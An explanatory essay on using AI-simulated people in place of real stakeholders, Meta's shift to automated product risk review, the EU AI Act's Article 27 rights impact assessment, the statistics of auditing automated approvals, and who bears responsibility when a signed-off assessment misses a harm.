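Critics worry that simulated members of a group are too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found that models may both misrepresent groups and understate the variety among their members.

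Chen and colleagues tested four newer models against two large surveys, one of American attitudes and one of values in 63 countries. The models matched overall patterns reasonably well, but none predicted an individual's answers better than simple statistical methods based on real responses, such as looking up the most common answer among people of the same age, sex, education and so on. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than these methods.

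Identity also predicted the models' simulated answers far more strongly than it predicts real people's. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

A single error can both flatten groups and exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose half of the patients from one community and 40% from another of equal size would hide distress from a therapist. Community then explains only about 1% of the variation in who hides distress, because people within each community differ so much. If a model simulates the shares as 90% and 10%, community explains 64%, and each group looks nearly uniform and very different from the other. Developers who relied on this simulation might adjust scores by ethnicity, and would still miss the many patients in the second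 community who hide distress.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for people whom a simulation leaves out altogether. They treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point, so that people with similar answers lie close together, and calculated a "respondent coverage gap":

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person

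The measure uses the 95th percentile of both distances, so it reflects the fit for the people whom the simulation matches worst. A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real people as another sample of real people would be.

| Method | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Drawing each answer separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
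| Also modelling which answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second method is crude, since it can produce a person whose answers make no sense together, yet it covered real people better than any of the six models did. It used the real answers, though, which a company usually lacks when it turns to simulation. Stronger models and more reasoning brought some results near or below those of the second method, but no setting beat the third.

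This measure matters for foresight because the person worth finding is often unusual. A set of simulated patients could have the right average level of distress but include no one who smiles while planning suicide.

These surveys cover politics and values, not the harms of AI. In a closer test, *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) had AI models and 190 participants judge 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. The models rated the comments less toxic than disabled people did. According to *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), this kind of harm often comes from assumptions in everyday language rather than open hatred, which may make it hard to spot. Current models may do better, but a company could only find out by asking disabled people.

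### What a better simulation would still lack

Even if a future model could predict exactly what a patient would say, that wouldn't mean she had agreed to let developers use its predictions in place of her own account. If they consulted the model instead of her, she couldn't change her mind after hearing their reasons, refuse to take part, or complain when they ignored her.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) summarises work by Agnew and colleagues, who found that proposals to replace research participants with models conflict with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. A model also preserves the attitudes in its training data even as real communities change their minds. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, warns that replacing people with models can take away marginalised people's chances to shape decisions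 directly, even as models improve.

Defenders of simulated patients can reply that the realistic alternative is often a developer guessing what patients think, and patients haven't consented to that either. An ethical matrix that ethicists fill in has the same weakness. This is a good reason to use simulated patients to come up with questions, but not to write "patients consulted" in an impact assessment. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation*, Zhou and colleagues likewise want people to use their method, which depends on simulated stakeholders, to start human thinking and not to replace participation.

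*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that if a community is simulated, its members should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour. Before the results influence policy, they should receive them in plain language, with an account of what the model can't capture and a formal chance to contest the interpretation. For the stress monitor, this would let former patients insist on measuring how many people leave therapy, which the developers might not have thought to count.

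### When real participation falls short

Asking real people doesn't guarantee any of this. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) argues that talk of "representation" can give surveys an illusion of rigour. Mun and colleagues balanced their first sample by ethnicity, age and sex, but everyone in it lived in the US and used an online survey site. Such a sample might include no one who has hidden suicidal thoughts from a therapist.

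Participation also takes work, often from people who have already suffered the harm in question. Participants in *Particip-AI* earned $9.67 an hour, or about four dollars for a typical session. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for two to two and a half hours, which included painful work that an AI company might otherwise have paid its own staff to do. They argue that pay should reflect people's emotional effort and the expertise they gained from experience. If a company expects former patients to relive a crisis without pay, it will mostly hear from those who can afford to volunteer.

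Organisers can also ignore what people tell them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* cites a scale of participation that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them, and finally letting them own the project. Most surveys stop at consultation. The 17% of participants in *Particip-AI* who said that nobody should develop their chosen use had no power to prevent it. A small panel of former patients who could delay the stress monitor's launch would have more influence than a survey of thousands.

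Even a well-paid panel with real power would probably miss some of the people it most needs. A patient who left therapy because she felt unseen is unlikely to answer a letter from the company that made the app. Simulated patients could help the company find such people. If one describes hiding distress behind a smile, the company can ask therapists and community groups whether they know anyone who has done this and would be willing to talk.

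## Speed, cost and responsibility in companies and law

Finding former patients, gaining their trust and listening to them can take weeks, and many companies want to launch sooner. Software can list the risks in minutes for very little money. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has built software into its approval process for new features.

### From human reviewers to an "instant decision"

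Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's risk reviews, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). They checked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and the feature couldn't launch until they approved it. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required Meta to do the privacy reviews.

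Allyn and Bond, who report for the US broadcaster NPR, obtained internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. In October 2025, Meta cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports a memo in which Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that technology could now handle many routine decisions, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". Protti published the company's own account in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*.

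| | Before the change | Plan in the 2025 documents | Meta's account in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Experts gather information and fill in forms, often for hours | The product team fills in a questionnaire | AI fills in key documents and scans the proposal for problems |
| Decision | Risk assessors approve the launch | The team usually gets an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, then confirms that it has met them | AI does a "first pass" in most cases, and experts check for accuracy |
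| Human review | By default | For some projects, such as those with new risks or where the team wants feedback | Mainly for new and high-impact cases |

The 2026 account emphasizes human checking more than the 2025 documents do. But Protti also writes that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default", and doesn't say whether experts check every automated result or only a sample.

Meta's main argument for the change is that it carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. Delay is probably a bigger obstacle to human review than working hours. As a rough calculation, suppose Meta did 20,000 reviews a year and held a workshop like those of Govers and colleagues for each one, with five people for an hour and three quarters. This would take 175,000 hours, or about 100 full-time jobs, and preparation and follow-up might triple that. Meta employed almost 76,000 people in June 2025.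 But a feature that is ready today would have to wait until five people could meet, and Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

### Who decides that a launch is low-risk?

Meta told Allyn and Bond that it automates only "low-risk decisions", keeps human experts for new and complex issues, and audits the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." In this account, people write rules in advance, for example about how a product must delete data, and software applies them. If the software flags a problem, or the rules don't cover something, the case goes to a person.

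Automated checks are a sensible way to handle familiar problems. If a company has already decided how its products must delete messages, another meeting about it adds little, and software will apply the rule even when staff are busy.

But deciding which launches are low-risk is itself a risk assessment. If the developers of the stress monitor described it as a "wellness feature", the software might apply the rules for step counters. The internal documents also show that Meta was considering automation in areas that are hard to call routine, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

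Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Box-ticking can happen even when every answer is true. Suppose one question on the form is whether the developers trained the stress monitor on recordings from a range of countries. They bought recordings from 12 countries, so they tick "yes". The people in the recordings were actors, but nobody learns this because the form has no question about it. If AI fills in the form first, overreliance is also a danger, because the team only has to agree with answers that already look complete.

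Krieger saw room for some automation in Meta's reviews. So did Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade. She said that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking its work.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, reject automated risk review altogether. Writing for EPIC, a US privacy group, they argue that AI only reproduces patterns, so software trained on Meta's past approvals would approve similar products and couldn't identify new risks. The point about past approvals is a good one if Meta trains its software that way, but it applies much less to software that follows rules written by people. The claim about new risks is too strong, since ExploreGen listed uses of facial recognition that its makers couldn't find in research papers.

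One of Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's examples also weakens the case for human review. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Better software for finding risks wouldn't have helped if these people had already considered this risk and accepted it. The example is stronger evidence for another of their arguments, that a company's leaders decide how much risk it takes, whoever does the reviews.

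Reviewers also need the power to stop a launch. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report in The Information that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. That loss could make products less safe even if the software found every risk that people used to find.

### What Meta has published about the results

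Protti writes that "the results are clear" and that the new system identifies risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but the article doesn't include figures on how many harmful launches the software missed or how often auditors disagreed with it. Meta doesn't appear to have published those figures since, or error rates for the old human reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made reviews better or worse.

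Meta is also disputing who can enforce its privacy promises. A lawyer for the company told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### What an audit can find

Meta's audits are an important part of its defence. An example with invented numbers illustrates what an audit can show. A company plans 1,000 launches, of which 20 would be seriously harmful. Screening software sends 100 launches to human reviewers and approves the other 900.

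| | Sent to reviewers | Passed by the software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not seriously harmful | 84 | 896 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software cut the work of reviewing 1,000 launches by 90% and still sent reviewers 80% of the harmful ones, missing four. A team that rushed through all 1,000 might have missed more.

The company then audits 100 of the 900 passed launches, chosen at random. The chance that the audit leaves out any one of the four harmful launches is 800/900. The chance that it leaves out all four is a little lower than this figure multiplied by itself four times, because each launch left out makes it slightly less likely that the next one is too:

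chance of including at least one = 1 − (800/900 × 799/899 × 798/898 × 797/897) ≈ 0.38

So the audit has about a 62% chance of including none of the four. The company might then truthfully announce that its auditors had checked 100 decisions and found no serious errors, but this would be weak evidence that the software works. Even if the software had passed all 20 harmful launches, an audit of this size would include none of them about 9% of the time.

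The auditors would have to check 474 launches, more than half of those the software had passed, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. Checking that many would use up most of the time saved.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful launch they review. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 20%. They could easily recognise even fewer if they read only the questionnaire that the product team filled in. An auditor who reads that the stress monitor's recordings came from 12 countries will probably agree with the software, because the questionnaire doesn't mention the actors.

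Auditors can improve their chances of finding a miss by looking where harm is more likely. Suppose 200 of the 900 passed launches involve children or health, and three of the four misses are among them. A random audit of 100 of those 200 has an 88% chance of including at least one. But the auditors would have to know where to look, and they could not find the fourth miss this way. A company therefore also needs some random checks of its other launches, to find out whether its idea of a sensitive product is right.

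A very large company can learn much more from random audits. With 20,000 launches a year and the same proportions, the software would miss 80 harmful ones. An audit of one in nine passed launches would include about nine of these, and almost certainly at least one, but the other 71 or so would still go ahead. If Meta audits on a similar scale, it should be able to estimate how often its software misses a serious risk, and could publish the estimate.

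### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will soon require some organisations to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before the first use of certain AI systems. They will have to assess the risks to rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

The duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use a system, not on the company that develops it. It applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services when they use AI for a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

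The stress monitor would probably be high-risk, because the list includes emotion recognition. A public clinic would have to do an Article 27 assessment before using it, but a therapist in purely private practice would not. Software that ranks job applicants is also on the list, but a private employer needs the assessment only if it provides public services. Developers of high-risk systems have separate duties, including risk management.

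The assessment has six parts. The table shows what a careful clinic might write.

| What Article 27 asks for | A clinic's answer about the stress monitor |
|---|---|
| How the organisation will use the system | Therapists see the score during video sessions |
| For how long and how often | In every remote session for a year |
| Which people and groups it is likely to affect in this setting | All remote patients, especially those who hide distress |
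| The specific risks of harm to them | A therapist sees a low score and doesn't ask about suicide |
| How people will oversee the system | Therapists ask about suicide whatever the score |
| What to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain | The clinic suspends the app, and patients can complain to a named doctor |

A less careful clinic could write "patients" in the third row and "inaccurate scores" in the fourth. It may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the app's developer. This saves work but carries over any omissions from the earlier assessment.

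### A later deadline and an automated questionnaire

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 27 still has the same six parts, according to a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty in Article 27 now begins on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

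The amendment also lets an organisation reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, a separate review that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. A clinic that has already described how it stores patients' recordings can refer to that description instead of writing it again.

The Commission's AI Office must produce a template for a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", to help organisations comply "in a simplified manner". This plan was in the original Act. The law doesn't say what the tool will do. It might only skip questions that don't apply, or it might draft the answers, which would make the process much more like Meta's.

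A questionnaire could help organisations that currently ask very little. According to slides on a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025), existing impact assessments did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights. The report is based on interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The slides call for clearer guidance, including templates and training. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) praises a Dutch procedure for its "strong reflection culture", but warns that it needs a facilitator to avoid becoming superficial.

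An organisation that fills in the form badly may face little punishment. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers who break Article 26, which covers how they use high-risk systems, but it sets no such fine for breaking Article 27, which requires the form. Member states can set their own penalties. Organisations must also send the completed form to a regulator, who could at least notice if 50 clinics submitted the same answers.

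Meta's platforms come under a different procedure in the European Union. For AI built into very large platforms, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) takes the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act as the starting point. Meta told staff in 2025 that its headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the EU, so the automated reviews may have had less effect there.

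### Naming affected people without asking them

Article 27 requires organisations to identify the groups that a system is likely to affect, but it doesn't require them to talk to anyone in those groups. One of the Act's recitals suggests involving stakeholders, but recitals explain the law and don't create duties. *Proposing PaFRIA*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, presents a participatory version of the assessment designed to fill this gap.

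CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) argues that an assessment should be more than a "pre-set, close-ended questionnaire". The federation wants organisations to address the concerns that participants raise, explain their decisions, and always be able to halt or refuse a system that crosses a red line. Under this approach, former patients could object to the stress monitor's single number, and the clinic would have to change it or explain why it had not.

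In May 2026, the European Commission published an expert note on these assessments, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). Participation has its own section in the note's method, after planning and risk analysis. One example, close to the stress monitor, is AI used in personalised medicine, which can harm the rights to health and non-discrimination if it under-represents some groups. But the note is advice for researchers applying for EU funding and their ethics reviewers. It "does not constitute official EU guidance" and can't oblige a clinic to consult patients.

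At a 2024 meeting on designing a template, Mantelero also stressed the value of expert assessment (Polytechnic University of Turin, *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI*, 2025). Experts alone might still not suspect that a smiling patient is in danger.

Patients' views could also enter through the data protection assessment. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board adopted a template for these assessments (EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026)) and opened it to consultation. Under the template, organisations seek the views of the people whose data they use, or of their representatives, only "where appropriate" (Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template* (2026)), so an organisation in a hurry can decide that it isn't appropriate.

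### Who answers for a missed harm

Suppose software drafts a public clinic's assessment of the stress monitor and doesn't mention patients who hide distress. A manager signs it after a quick look, and a few months later a therapist misses a patient's crisis. The software can't be held responsible, because it has no money to compensate the patient and no job to lose.

Article 27 requires the clinic to do the assessment, whether a person or a program writes it. Liability law would determine whether the patient could win compensation, and from whom. Moral responsibility is wider, because several people could have prevented the harm. The app's developers knew, or could have found out, that actors made the recordings. The clinic's directors chose the drafting software and decided how much time the manager would have to check its work.

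If the manager signs the assessment without thinking about its contents, the signature doesn't make the patient any safer, because the assessment hasn't changed. It could even make her less safe if the therapists take it as proof that someone has checked the app. The signature also makes the manager the easiest person to blame. That may be fair if the manager had an afternoon to read the assessment, knew how therapists use the score and could have refused to sign. It is much less fair if the manager had to sign 40 assessments a day, with 12 minutes for each, and had no authority to reject any. In that case, more of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload.

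The same reasoning applies to Meta. Protti writes that "humans remain the architects of our risk review systems", and Sherman says that people write the rules. If so, the people who wrote and approved the rules share responsibility for what the rules miss, as do the executives who decided which launches could skip human review. A product team is also responsible if it gives misleading answers, but much less so if it honestly answers a badly designed questionnaire.

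Automation could make it easier to work out who was responsible for a harm. A company can keep every questionnaire, the rule that approved each launch and the version of the software that applied the rule, while people may forget what they said in a meeting. A company would also find it hard to call a harm unforeseeable if its software had listed the risk and an employee had deleted the entry.

But a company could abuse a generated list. It could keep hundreds of risks on file, do nothing about most of them, and later point out that it had identified the one that came true. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using agents for breadth and experts for judgement, but this would prevent the abuse only if the experts had enough time to choose between the risks and enough authority to act on them.

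A company can check whether its sign-off is more than a formality by counting how often the person who signs changes or rejects anything. If a manager has approved 500 assessments in a row without a correction, either the software makes very few mistakes or the manager isn't reading the assessments. To find out which, the company could occasionally include an assessment with an obvious gap, such as a therapy app assessment that never mentions suicide, and see whether the manager signs it.
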